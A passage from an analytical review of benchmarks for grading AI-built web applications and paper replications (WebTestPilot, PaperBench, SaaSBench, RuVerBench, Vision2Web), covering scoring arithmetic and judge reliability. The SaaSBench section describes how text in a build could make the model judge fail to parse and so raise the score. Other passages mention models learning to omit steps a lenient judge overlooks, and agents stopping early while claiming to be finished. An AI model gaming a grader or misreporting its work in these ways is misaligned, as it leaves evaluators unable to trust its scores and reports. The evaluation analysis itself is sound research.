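A tester also needs to know what the application should show after each action. Software testers call the source of this knowledge the oracle. A model's opinion from just looking at the page is an unstable oracle. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed five models a screenshot of a shopping cart, asked each model ten times whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers.

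Their tool has a model write the expected result as a short program, and the computer then evaluates that program. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the written requirement into steps. Each step has a condition that must hold beforehand, an action, and an expectation for afterwards.
2. The model defines the things on the page that matter for the step as data structures. A cart, for instance, is a list of products, and each product has a name, a price that can't be negative, and a quantity.
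3. The model writes the condition and the expectation as checks on these structures. It can use the current page and any earlier page of the same test.
4. The tool checks the condition, performs the action and checks the expectation. If a check fails, the tool tries again, once in the published experiments, and then reports a bug.

For example, a step might be to click "Add to Cart", with the expectation that the product is then in the cart. The tool reads the product's details from the product page and the cart's contents from before and after the click. It then checks that every earlier item is still there, that the new product has the right name and price, and that the subtotal has risen by exactly that price. The requirement covers only the product being in the cart. To make the comparison, the tool must identify which earlier page was also the cart page. It looks for the earlier page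 with the most similar structure and has a model compare the two screenshots.

For the parking application, the same method would compare Ana's list of reservations before and after she reserves space 14. It would catch a build that saves the wrong day or deletes an older reservation. But the comparison covers only pages on the route the requirement describes. If no requirement mentions Ben, nothing directs the tool to sign in as a second member. Teoh and colleagues assume complete requirements that list every condition, action and expected outcome in order.

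These derived checks can also be too strict. The published cart check requires every product already in the cart to keep its quantity, so it fails if the customer adds a second camera of the same kind and the cart correctly changes the quantity from one to two. The problem doesn't arise in the example because the cart starts out empty, and the tool might avoid it elsewhere because it writes a new check for every situation. A shop that takes 10% off the second item would also fail the subtotal check, even if its owner wants the discount.

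### High scores with detailed requirements

The researchers tested their tool on four established open-source applications: BookStack for documentation, Indico for events, InvoiceNinja for invoices and PrestaShop for online shops. They wrote 100 requirements, mostly from the user manuals, and planted one bug for each. To keep the bugs realistic, they sampled a tenth of 2,043 bug reports from the four projects and identified four kinds of fault in the sample: missing page elements, wrong data, actions that have no effect, and links that lead to the wrong place. They excluded crashes and purely cosmetic faults.

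WebTestPilot found the bugs with a precision and a recall of 0.96. PinATA, an earlier testing agent that keeps its notes in ordinary text, had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69. With 100 planted bugs, that works out to about 4 false alarms for WebTestPilot and close to 200 for PinATA. When the researchers recreated 23 real bugs from the projects' histories, WebTestPilot detected 22 and PinATA 15.

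These results look far better than those in WebTestBench, but the task was easier. The requirements in this test set give the steps to follow, such as clicking "Books" in the navigation, and the expected result, such as a page that lists the books, so the tool didn't have to decide which features to test. The applications were also mature programs with a single planted bug per test. The same team built both the tool and the test set.

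The tool depended heavily on the wording of the requirements. When the researchers removed a tenth of the sentences, the share of tests it completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. It fell just as far when they shortened the requirements to brief notes, or rewrote them in another style without meaning to remove information. People who ask for an application in a sentence or two leave out far more than a tenth of what a tester needs.

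In a trial with China Mobile, the tool tested a half-finished warehouse management system against its requirements document and found eight bugs in 33 minutes. Five were data faults, such as a supplier menu with no suppliers and a warehouse menu that didn't match the warehouses in the system. These are close to faked features, because the menus appear on the page but don't have the right data. Teoh and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the tool raised in this trial.

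### AppEvalPilot and the meaning of 92% accuracy

AppEvalPilot is an earlier agent that writes its own tests for new builds. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with RealDevBench, a set of 194 requests for websites, data analyses, dashboards and games. Every request includes a list of features, and many come with files such as a résumé or a table of sales data. The agent's prompt contains examples of good test cases and an instruction to write 15 to 20 new ones. It then operates the application with simulated mouse and keyboard input and marks each case as passed, failed or uncertain. Uncertain cases score zero, the same as failures. Testing one application took about nine minutes and cost 26 cents.

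The comparison with human testers used 49 applications built by Lovable. Three professional testers carried out the test cases that the agent had written, and the agent's verdicts had an accuracy of 0.92 against theirs. Browser-Use, a general browser agent, reached 0.76. The paper's conclusion gives an accuracy of "up to 87%" and doesn't explain why this differs from 0.92.

The average scores give an estimate of Cohen's kappa. The human testers passed 65% of the test cases and the agent passed 74%, so chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.74 + 0.35 × 0.26 = 0.57. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.81, so the agreement is well above chance. But the agent's pass rate was nine points higher than the humans', and they disagreed on only about 8% of the cases, so nearly all the disagreements must be false passes. By this estimate, the agent accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the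 cases that the humans had rejected or left uncertain.

One of the agent's instructions allows such mistakes by letting it check one of several similar items, such as links to different social networks, and assume that the others work. A build with one working link and four dead ones could therefore pass.

The 0.92 measures only how well the agent carries out its own tests, because the humans judged only the cases that the agent had written. It would be just as high if the agent had forgotten half of the requirements. To check the whole process, the human testers also scored each application against the feature list in the request, without using the agent's test cases. These scores correlated with the agent's at 0.85. The averages were also nearly the same, at 0.74 for the humans and 0.73 for the agent, so the agent wasn't more generous on average, which a high correlation alone wouldn't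 rule out. All 49 applications came from one builder, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would do on builds with other kinds of faults.

The feature lists specified much of what the agents in WebTestBench had to work out themselves. The request for a card game, for instance, lists a turn counter, a computer opponent and a replay button. The prompt also tells the agent to write only tests that are directly related to the requirements. This keeps correct builds from failing on invented rules, but an agent that follows it strictly would probably not test whether Ana and Ben can both reserve space 14 unless the feature list mentions double booking.

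### Writing the inferred rule into the request

*E2Edev* avoided the problem by working backwards from 46 finished web projects on GitHub. It used language models to read the code and derived 244 requirements and 703 tests from it. Each test follows the "given, when, then" form, with a starting situation, an action and an expected result, and is run by a Python script. The original project shows the right result for every test.

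People still had to change about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the test cases, mostly because the descriptions were too vague to turn into scripts. In about 20% of cases, the model could not get a script to run properly within six attempts, so a person finished it.

In an earlier attempt, five people without training in software testing wrote requirements and tests by chatting with a language model. On the one project that all five worked on, they produced 14 different test cases in total, and their agreement was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. Agreement rose to about 0.79 with the later method, but that method also made agreement easier, since the reviewers judged an existing list instead of each writing their own. The low figure is a reason to be cautious about any reference checklist. Kong and colleagues had their annotators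 check each other's work, but they don't report how much of the reference list a second person would have written independently, so there is no human result to compare with the models' best coverage of 66%.

Human review also missed an empty check. One of the 46 projects is a piano that plays a note and highlights the key when the user clicks it. The test has a step for the sound, but that step's script contains only the Python command `pass`, which does nothing. A silent piano passes as long as its keys light up. The team reports that all of its tests pass on the original projects, but that can't reveal this fault, because an empty check passes on every program.

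The piano's other checks are strict, and they are fair only because the request contains every detail. It gives the test label of each key, the name of the style that highlights it, and the 150 milliseconds after which the highlight must disappear. When reviewers changed a test, the team also revised the requirement to match, so a builder never has to guess what the tests require. Even so, the best combination of model and coding framework in the main comparison, GPT-Engineer with Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfied only 53.8% of the requirements.

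For the parking application, this would mean adding a sentence to the specification before building starts: "Two members cannot reserve the same space for overlapping times." The conflict test would then be fair to every build, and a tester could no longer assume that reservations last all day. But the benchmark would no longer measure whether a model thinks of the conflict without help. An ordinary user will probably not mention overlapping reservations, but will still expect the application to prevent them.

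## PaperBench and SaaSBench, which split a build into graded requirements

Testers don't have to guess a rule, such as a ban on overlapping reservations, if it is written down. A large program needs hundreds of such rules, and someone has to decide how much each one counts toward the grade. PaperBench arranges its requirements in trees and has a model judge check the items at the bottom of each tree. SaaSBench arranges its requirements in a graph, where some checks depend on others, and runs most of the checks as ordinary code.

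### Rebuilding a paper's experiments from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, asks an agent to reproduce the experiments in a machine learning paper. Grading the result poses the same problem as grading an interactive application. The agent starts from a written description with no code, and two correct submissions may have no functions in common.

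PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives a paper and a sheet of clarifications from its authors. It must deliver a code repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs every experiment. It may search the web but may not use the authors' own code. The PaperBench team searched the agents' logs for forbidden URLs, found 10 violations in 646 runs and set those runs' scores to zero.

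After the agent finishes, the team copies its files to a clean machine and runs the script there. This separates results the program computes from results the agent typed into a file. The script's log and output files become evidence for the grade.

### Writing the trees

Two research engineers drafted a requirement tree for each paper, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. It also tried having models write the trees, but the models could not produce reliable ones from start to finish.

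The top of each tree states the whole task, for instance that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. The branches below it split the task into narrower requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each of the lowest ones, called leaves, in less than 15 minutes. One leaf for a reinforcement learning paper requires the program to sort reward values into 32 bins and gives the exact calculation. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest.

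The agent never sees the tree, so it has to work out from the paper what matters, much as the testers in WebTestBench had to work out what to check. Starace's team acknowledges that other trees for the same paper would be just as valid, so a score depends partly on the choices the tree's writers made.

### Three kinds of leaf

The judge marks each leaf as met or not met. For every leaf it receives the documentation and the `reproduce.sh` script, along with other evidence that depends on the leaf's kind. The last column gives totals over the 20 papers.

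| Kind of leaf | What it asks | Further evidence for the judge | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code appear to do this correctly? | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this step happen when the script ran? | Source code and log | 4,076 |
| Result match | Do the new results support this finding of the paper? | Log and output files | 566 |

PaperBench uses code, execution and result leaves. Replication means matching the results, so result leaves alone would be enough in principle, but most submissions would then score close to zero and small improvements would not show. Code leaves alone would not be enough, because a reader cannot always tell whether a program is correct. A submission without the reproduction script gets zero on every execution and result leaf.

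### How points move up the tree

A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. Each item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

score = (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …) / (weight₁ + weight₂ + …)

The same calculation repeats up to the top, which gives the final score. A weight is an item's importance relative to its neighbors in the same branch, not its difficulty.

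In a hypothetical example, a paper's only finding is that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than the standard method does. An agent submits a program with a sign error in the new method, so the classifier trains badly.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Share of final score | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (1) | The code divides the images into training and test sets as in the paper (1) | 6.25% | Met |
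| | The classifier has the layers that the paper describes (1) | 6.25% | Met |
| Methods (3) | The code contains the new method (2) | 25% | Not met |
| | The code contains the standard method (1) | 12.5% | Met |
| Runs (2) | The script trains with the new method and records the accuracy (1) | 12.5% | Met |
| | The script trains with the standard method and records the accuracy (1) | 12.5% | Met |
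| Result (2) | The new method is more accurate (1) | 25% | Not met |

The methods branch scores (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 1/3. The final score is then

(1 × 1 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 50%

Routine work earns the submission half of the points, even though the paper's only finding is missing. If the judge overlooks the sign error when it reads the code, the score rises to 75%. Raising the weight of the result branch from 2 to 6 lowers the score from 50% to 33%, but no choice of weights makes the other points depend on the result. A parking application would have the same problem. If its tree had branches for accounts, a map of the spaces and a calendar, a build could earn most of the points without ever storing a reservation.

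A tree can keep a large group of similar requirements from dominating the grade. In the largest tree, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are execution leaves. They would make up 92% of the grade in a flat list with equal weights, but in a tree they share the weight of their branches, regardless of how many leaves there are. The leaf counts don't include the weights, so they don't show how much of the score depends on the 566 result leaves.

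Agents seem to have earned much of their credit for writing code. Their scripts could run for up to 12 hours but ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which is very short for a paper's full set of experiments. The team also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and runs nothing. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent program. For o1, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score explains less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Other researchers have adopted the variant anyway. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev, so its scores come from a judge that only reads code.

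### Testing the judge

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so the team built a model judge. The judge checks each leaf in a separate call, using the paper, the leaf and its surrounding requirements, and the relevant files. If the files are too long, the judge first ranks them by relevance and reads at most ten. Papers have an average of 416 leaves, so grading one submission uses about 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

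The team tested the judge on partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team treated their grades as correct. The table gives averages over the five papers.

| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
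| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random verdicts | $0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The team chose o3-mini, which scored within a point of o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

An accuracy of 0.83 means the judge gets about one leaf in six wrong. If people had marked half the leaves as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.66. The test doesn't show how often two human experts would disagree, because the team used a single set of human verdicts as the standard.

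The error rates also don't carry over directly to agents' submissions. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet leaves everywhere, even a worthless submission would score around 17%, but GPT-4o's submissions averaged 4.1% on the full benchmark and o3-mini's averaged 2.6%. This may be partly because submissions without a script automatically fail two kinds of leaf. The judge probably also makes fewer false passes when there is little code that could look right, and it may make more when an agent writes a lot of plausible code. PaperBench leaves tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

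### Agents and doctoral researchers

In April 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less. Most models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or could not continue. When the team removed the option to stop and told the models to work step by step, o1's score rose to 24.4% and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%. All of these models are now long out of date.

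The human comparison is more durable. The team recruited eight people who had or were working toward a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) describes a harder set, PaperBench+, for which experts wrote original replication tasks.

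### SaaSBench, where checks depend on each other

In the invented tree, the finding depends on a correct implementation of the new method, but the arithmetic scores the two separately. PaperBench represents such links only implicitly, through the order of items in a branch, and Starace and colleagues suggest a dependency graph as a possible improvement.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph. SaaS stands for software as a service, meaning business programs that customers use over the internet. Each of the benchmark's 30 tasks is modeled on an established open-source product, such as the forum software Discourse or the scheduling service Cal.com. Agents have up to three hours to build the program from scratch in a prepared environment, and may not copy existing code. The tasks have 5,370 checks in total, with 6,167 dependencies between them.

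The specifications average 4,363 lines, compared with less than a page in Vibe Code Bench. They prescribe the programming tools, the database tables, and the addresses at which the server must accept requests. A separate file specifies details such as what happens to deleted items. Because every build must follow these conventions, the checks can be fixed scripts. For example, to check that a forum can create topics, the grader sends a request to the prescribed address, reads the topic's number from the reply, and looks for the topic in the PostgreSQL database. A build that reports success without storing anything fails the last step.

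The team included a task only if the original product passed all its checks, with some tolerance for those scored by a model. This catches checks that no program could pass, but not checks that are too easy, such as the empty piano test in E2Edev, or checks that only the original happens to pass.

Suppose five of the forum's checks are worth 10 points each, and creating a topic fails:

| Check | Depends on | Result | Points |
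|---|---|---|---|
| Create an administrator account | – | Passed | 10 |
| Create a category | Administrator account | Passed | 10 |
| Create a topic | Administrator account | Failed | 0 |
| Reply to a topic | Create a topic | Skipped | 0 |
| Find a topic by searching | Create a topic | Skipped | 0 |

The build scores 20 of 50 points, or 40%. Ren's team says that skipping the last two checks keeps a basic fault from counting against the build repeatedly. But the skipped checks still score zero and their points stay in the total, so the build gets the same grade as if it had failed them. Skipping mainly helps with diagnosis, because the report shows one failure and two checks skipped because of it, instead of three failures.

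The graph also increases the effect of grader errors on the score. If the check for creating a topic wrongly fails a working build, the build also loses the points for replies and searches.

### Three ways to score a check

Each check runs a series of small steps, such as sending a request, signing in, or querying the database. SaaSBench scores the checks in three ways:

- **Binary** checks give full points only if every step succeeds, and stop at the first failure. The team uses them for security and permissions, where one hole defeats the purpose.
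- **Weighted** checks run every step and give points in proportion to the steps that succeed. If a check worth 10 points has five steps and three succeed, the build gets 6 points.
- **Judge** checks ask a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score something that a script can't measure, such as the layout of a page or the organization of the code.

A check that earns any points counts as passed, and the checks that depend on it can then run. For example, if creating a topic were a weighted check with five steps, a build that got only one step right would still go on to the reply and search checks.

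For the forum's home page, the judge receives a screenshot and the page's code. It checks whether the page has a list of topics, a navigation bar, a way to browse categories, and a professional layout. It gives one score from 0 to 6 for all four, so people can't tell from a score of 4 which one was missing.

Only 402 of the benchmark's 18,196 steps are judge calls, and only 148, or less than 1%, open a page, take a screenshot or operate the interface. A fifth of the points are for "quality", which includes how the pages look, so a build with a bad interface loses some points. But a build with a working server could still earn much of the total even if its buttons did nothing. Vibe Code Bench has the opposite weakness, because its agent sees only the screen.

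### When a judge call fails

The judge must answer in JSON with a score and a short explanation. If the judge is unavailable or its answer can't be parsed, SaaSBench excludes the check from both the points earned and the points available, so that a build isn't penalized for a fault in the grader.

Suppose a task has 100 points, 80 for scripted checks and 20 for judge checks, and a build earns 32 of the 80. The table shows what happens if every judge call fails.

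| What a working judge would give | Score with a working judge | Score if SaaSBench drops the judge checks | Score if failed calls counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 32% | 40% | 32% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 20 of 20 | 52% | 40% | 32% |

Dropping the checks whose judge calls failed gives the build the same percentage on the judged part as it earned on the rest, which raises the score of a poorly designed program and lowers the score of a well-designed one. Counting failed calls as zero would never raise a score, but an outage would then lower the scores of good builds.

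A single failed judge call matters much less. If a build earns 34 of the 174 points in SaaSBench's smallest task and would get nothing for a 6-point judge check, a failed call removes those 6 points from the total and raises the score from 19.5% to 20.2%. In the largest task, with 1,489 points, the difference would be barely visible. Ren's team also records how many points it has dropped, so readers can see when the effect is large.

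This rule could create a loophole, because the judge reads the build's own code and pages, and text in them might cause it to answer in an unreadable format. A poorly designed build would then score higher than if the judge had answered properly. There is no sign that any agent has tried this, but if the scores were used as training rewards, a model that happened to write such text would get a higher reward.

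### A fifth of the points, not a fifth of the programs

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 20.68%, using the Claude Code agent program. The eight models averaged 11.64% in Claude Code and 9.26% in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. SaaSBench calls this score "Pass@1", but it is the average share of points earned in one attempt, not the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, as the term normally means. A score of 20.68% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the programs worked.

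SaaSBench's scores by category are hard to reconcile with its overall score. The best system's category scores range from 22.8% for getting the program to start to 2.7% for quality, and they average about 9% when weighted by the points available in each category. The overall score does match the scores by type of business software. It gives each task equal weight, so high scores on small tasks may explain some of the gap between it and the 9% average. SaaSBench doesn't discuss this gap.

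Most failures occurred early. The team sorted 480 parts of the builds by how far they got. In 63.5%, the program never ran reliably. In another 32.1%, the program was reachable from outside, but essentials such as sign-in or the database tables were incomplete. Only 3.8% got far enough for the business rules to become the main problem. Some models stopped too soon. In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 worked for an average of seven minutes of the three hours available and scored 7.44%.

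These failures currently limit what the benchmark can measure. When a program doesn't start, all the checks that depend on it score zero, so the thousands of checks on permissions, billing and search don't measure what the model could do in those areas. Zeeter's broken sign-up had the same effect on a smaller scale.

### How reliably a model checks one item

PaperBench relies on a model judge for every leaf, and SaaSBench relies on one for its judge checks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using RuVerBench, their data set of 2,458 items. For each item, a model reads an output and one requirement and decides whether the output meets it.

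The 843 coding items come from 210 tasks in existing software projects. The judge reads the full record of a coding agent's work, including its messages, its commands and their results. These records average 49,400 tokens. The requirements cover the requested change, the agent's planning and tool use, and the project's rules. For example, one requires the agent to read a file before editing it. Nobody runs the finished software, so the test measures how well models check long records of work, and only indirectly how well they would check a new application.

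Two groups of people labeled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. They then settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. In the coding part, agents met 698 requirements and missed 145, so a judge that passed everything would agree with the labels 83% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the team uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements the judge passes and the share of unmet ones it fails. Passing everything gives 50%. The team calculates balanced accuracy for each of the four types of requirement and averages the results.

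| Judge | Balanced accuracy on coding items |
|---|---|
| Human annotators, average of the two groups | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% |

The best model comes close to the human groups, although the comparison favors the humans because the final labels came from their work. SaaSBench's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was not among the 18 models tested. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 83.0% overall but only 72.1% on requirements about tools.

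Balanced accuracy gives the factor J from Gupta and Joshi's review, since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. GPT-5.4 has a J of about 0.79 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.43. In a requirement tree, J shows how much of the real difference between two builds remains after grading. Suppose one build meets 20% of its leaves and another 80%, and the judge randomly misgrades 10.6% of met leaves and 10.6% of unmet ones. The weaker build would get 0.106 + 0.788 × 0.2 = 26%, and the stronger one 0.106 + 0.788 × 0.8 = 74%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 47, but the order stays the same. Judge errors distort the results much less here than in a workflow where every step has to pass.

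The errors are systematic, however. Peng's team found two main causes of wrong verdicts. Models accepted partial evidence as full proof, or they added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. On the coding items, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A model trained with a lenient judge could learn to leave out the steps that the judge tends to overlook.

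### Checking several items at once

Grading each requirement in its own call is expensive because the judge has to reread the same long record each time. Putting several requirements into one call is cheaper, and Peng's team tried this with six models on a fifth of the data. The table shows how many points four of those models gained or lost on the coding requirements, compared with grading one requirement per call.

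| Requirements per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| 3 | −11.5 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| 4 | −15.7 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| 5 | −25.8 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% with single items on the full data, so a loss of 31 points would bring it close to guessing. The rest of RuVerBench consists of research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and no model lost more than 6.5 points on them. The team attributes the difference to the coding records, where the evidence for each requirement is scattered over many commands and repairs.

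The figures are rough because a fifth of the coding data contains only about 29 unmet requirements, or roughly seven for each of the four types. A single wrong verdict on one of them can move a judge's score by almost two points. One model gained 6.6 points with three items per call, but all six models got worse with four or five, and most of those losses are far too large to be noise.

PaperBench's judge avoids this problem by checking every leaf separately, which is a large part of why grading a submission costs $66. SaaSBench puts several questions into one call, as it does for the forum's home page, and its judge gives them a joint score instead of separate verdicts. RuVerBench doesn't test that format.

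### What repeated votes can correct

A model may give different verdicts when it judges the same item twice. One remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority. If the model is right with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, the majority vote is correct 97.2% of the time, so voting removes most of the occasional errors. For p = 0.1, it is correct only 2.8% of the time, so if the model usually makes a mistake, voting makes that mistake almost certain.

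On coding items, three votes raised the six models' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, 3.3 points with three votes and 4.3 with five. Further votes added little, and the team suggests starting with three to five. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but scored 3.6 points lower with nine than with one. On about a fifth of the items, most of its nine runs were wrong, so with more votes it settled on the wrong answer.

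Asking different models might work better than asking one model repeatedly, because different models make different mistakes. When Peng's team compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, only 20.6% of their errors on the coding items overlapped on average. The team tested voting only with repeated answers from a single model, so the results don't show how much a mixed panel would help.

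## Vision2Web and ArtifactsBench, which grade how a build looks

The judges in PaperBench and SaaSBench mostly work with code, logs and database replies. Grading how an application looks requires pictures, and the method depends on whether a target picture exists. A company with a designer has images of the finished pages before anyone writes code, so a grader can compare the build with them. A person who asks for a parking application in one sentence has no such images, so the grader has to judge the page on its own merits. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) grades websites against target images, and *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades small interactive programs that have no target.

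### Three ways to compare two pictures

Pixel similarity is the simplest comparison. The grader lays the screenshot of the build over the target and counts the pixels that have the same color.

Suppose the parking application has a page 400 pixels high that lists ten free spaces, each shown as a dark bar that a member clicks to reserve the space. The bars are 20 pixels high and as wide as the page, with a white gap of 20 pixels below each one. One build copies the target exactly, except that everything sits 10 pixels lower. For each bar, 10 rows that should be dark are now white and 10 that should be white are now dark, so 200 of the page's 400 rows differ and the pixel similarity is 50%. If everything sat 20 pixels lower, each bar would cover a gap and no pixel would match, though most people would see only a slightly wider margin at the top. Another build looks exactly like the target and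 has a pixel similarity of 100%, even though nothing happens when a member clicks a bar.

Structural similarity compares the arrangement of a page instead of its single pixels. A common version, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images. It still suffers when the page shifts, because it compares patches at the same position. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, took a different route. They gave models screenshots of 484 real web pages and asked for code that reproduces them. To grade the results, their program finds the blocks of text on both pages and pairs them up by their wording. It then calculates four scores:

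- **Block-Match** is the total size of the paired blocks on both pages, divided by the total size of all blocks on both pages. Missing blocks and invented ones both lower it.
- **Text** is the share of characters that paired blocks have in common.
- **Position** is 1 minus the distance between the centers of two paired blocks, as a fraction of the page's width or height, whichever gives the larger distance.
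- **Color** measures how different the text colors look to the human eye.

The table applies pixel similarity and two of these scores to the parking page, ignoring the lettering on the bars.

| Difference from the target | Identical pixels | Block-Match | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sits 10 pixels lower | 50% | 100% | 97.5% |
| One of the ten bars is missing | 95% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Clicking a bar does nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

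Pairing the blocks solves the problem of the shift, but the dead bars still get full marks everywhere.

Embedding similarity uses a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. Si and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and painted over the text first so that only the visual design counted. Small shifts have little effect on the score, but serious faults also lower it too little. In their main comparison, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 93.0 out of 100 on Block-Match and the worst, the small model Idefics2-8B, scored 12.3, yet their CLIP similarity scores were 90.4 and 78.4.

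To test how well the scores predict human opinion, Si and colleagues had five people vote on which page in each pair of generated pages was closer to the original. A statistical model that combined all five scores predicted the winner in 79.9% of 435 unseen comparisons. Position and Block-Match had the most weight. Text similarity had a slightly negative weight, which fits people looking at the layout without reading every word.

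These measures all score closeness to the target rather than quality, so they also take points off a copy that improves on its original. When people compared original pages with GPT-4V's copies without knowing which was which, they thought the copy was better designed in 64% of cases.

Design2Code covers only static pages, and Si's team lists interactive pages as future work. Researchers still use it for static pages. It is one of two test sets for *MulFCoder* (2026), a system that writes frontend code from images.

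### Vision2Web's three levels

Vision2Web, which appeared at ICML 2026, extends the comparison from single pages to whole websites. It has 193 tasks, 918 target images (called prototypes) and 1,255 test cases. The pages come from the same public web crawl as Design2Code's. Automatic filters reduced the candidates to 7,391, and reviewers chose the final set by hand.

| Level | Tasks | What the coding agent gets | What it must build |
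|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | 100 | The same page as it looks on a desktop, a tablet and a phone | One page that matches at all three sizes |
| Interactive frontend | 66 | About six images and a short text on how the pages connect | Several pages with working navigation |
| Full-stack website | 27 | About eight or nine images and a requirements document | A complete site with accounts, a server and stored data |

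Frontend tasks have 7.5 test cases on average, and full-stack tasks have 28.2. Static-page tasks have none because they are graded only on how the page looks.

The levels show where an agent breaks down, as intended. The table gives scores out of 100 for three models in the OpenHands agent program.

| Model | Static pages, appearance | Full-stack sites, appearance | Full-stack sites, function |
|---|---|---|---|
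| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.8 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 18.3 | 49.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview copied single pages best but did worst of the three on complete sites. All 27 of GPT-5's sites started, and they passed half of the functional checks, but the pages looked little like the images. A grade for appearance alone would have hidden how much of GPT-5's work functioned. These models are a year old, so the differences between the columns are now more useful than the scores.

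### An agent for the functions, a judge for the appearance

He's team divides the grading between a browser agent and a model judge. Both follow a written workflow, which contains functional checks for the agent and visual checks for the judge. One published workflow tests how members of a forum write a post:

1. The agent logs in with a given phone number and clicks "Post" in the navigation bar.
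2. The judge compares the page that opens with the target image for writing a post.
3. The agent types a title, chooses a topic and a sub-topic, and checks that the page shows all three.
4. The agent clicks "Submit" with the content still empty. The site must refuse and display an error message.
5. The agent fills in the content and submits again. The site must open the new post with the right title and content.

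Each functional check in Vision2Web has a goal, a list of actions and a list of things that must be true afterwards. Vision2Web found that a loose goal such as "test the login function" makes an agent wander through the site and get different results from run to run. It also puts features that depend on each other, such as browsing products and paying for them, into separate workflows, so that one fault doesn't block the checks that come after it. The functional score is the share of functional checks that pass, with no threshold for a whole workflow.

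A target image makes such steps easier to write. Vibe Code Bench couldn't refer to a button in Zeeter by its label, because builds word their buttons differently. The forum's images show a button labeled "Continue", so the workflow can include a step to click it. A build that uses another label hasn't followed its instructions.

At a visual check, the judge receives the target image and a screenshot of the page. It divides the page into blocks, such as a navigation bar or a list of posts, and gives each one a score:

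| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible difference |
| 0.75 | Off by less than two pixels, or with small typing errors |
| 0.5 | Roughly in place, but with visible errors in position, spacing or text |
| 0.25 | Recognizable, but badly placed and mostly wrong |
| 0 | Missing or completely misplaced |

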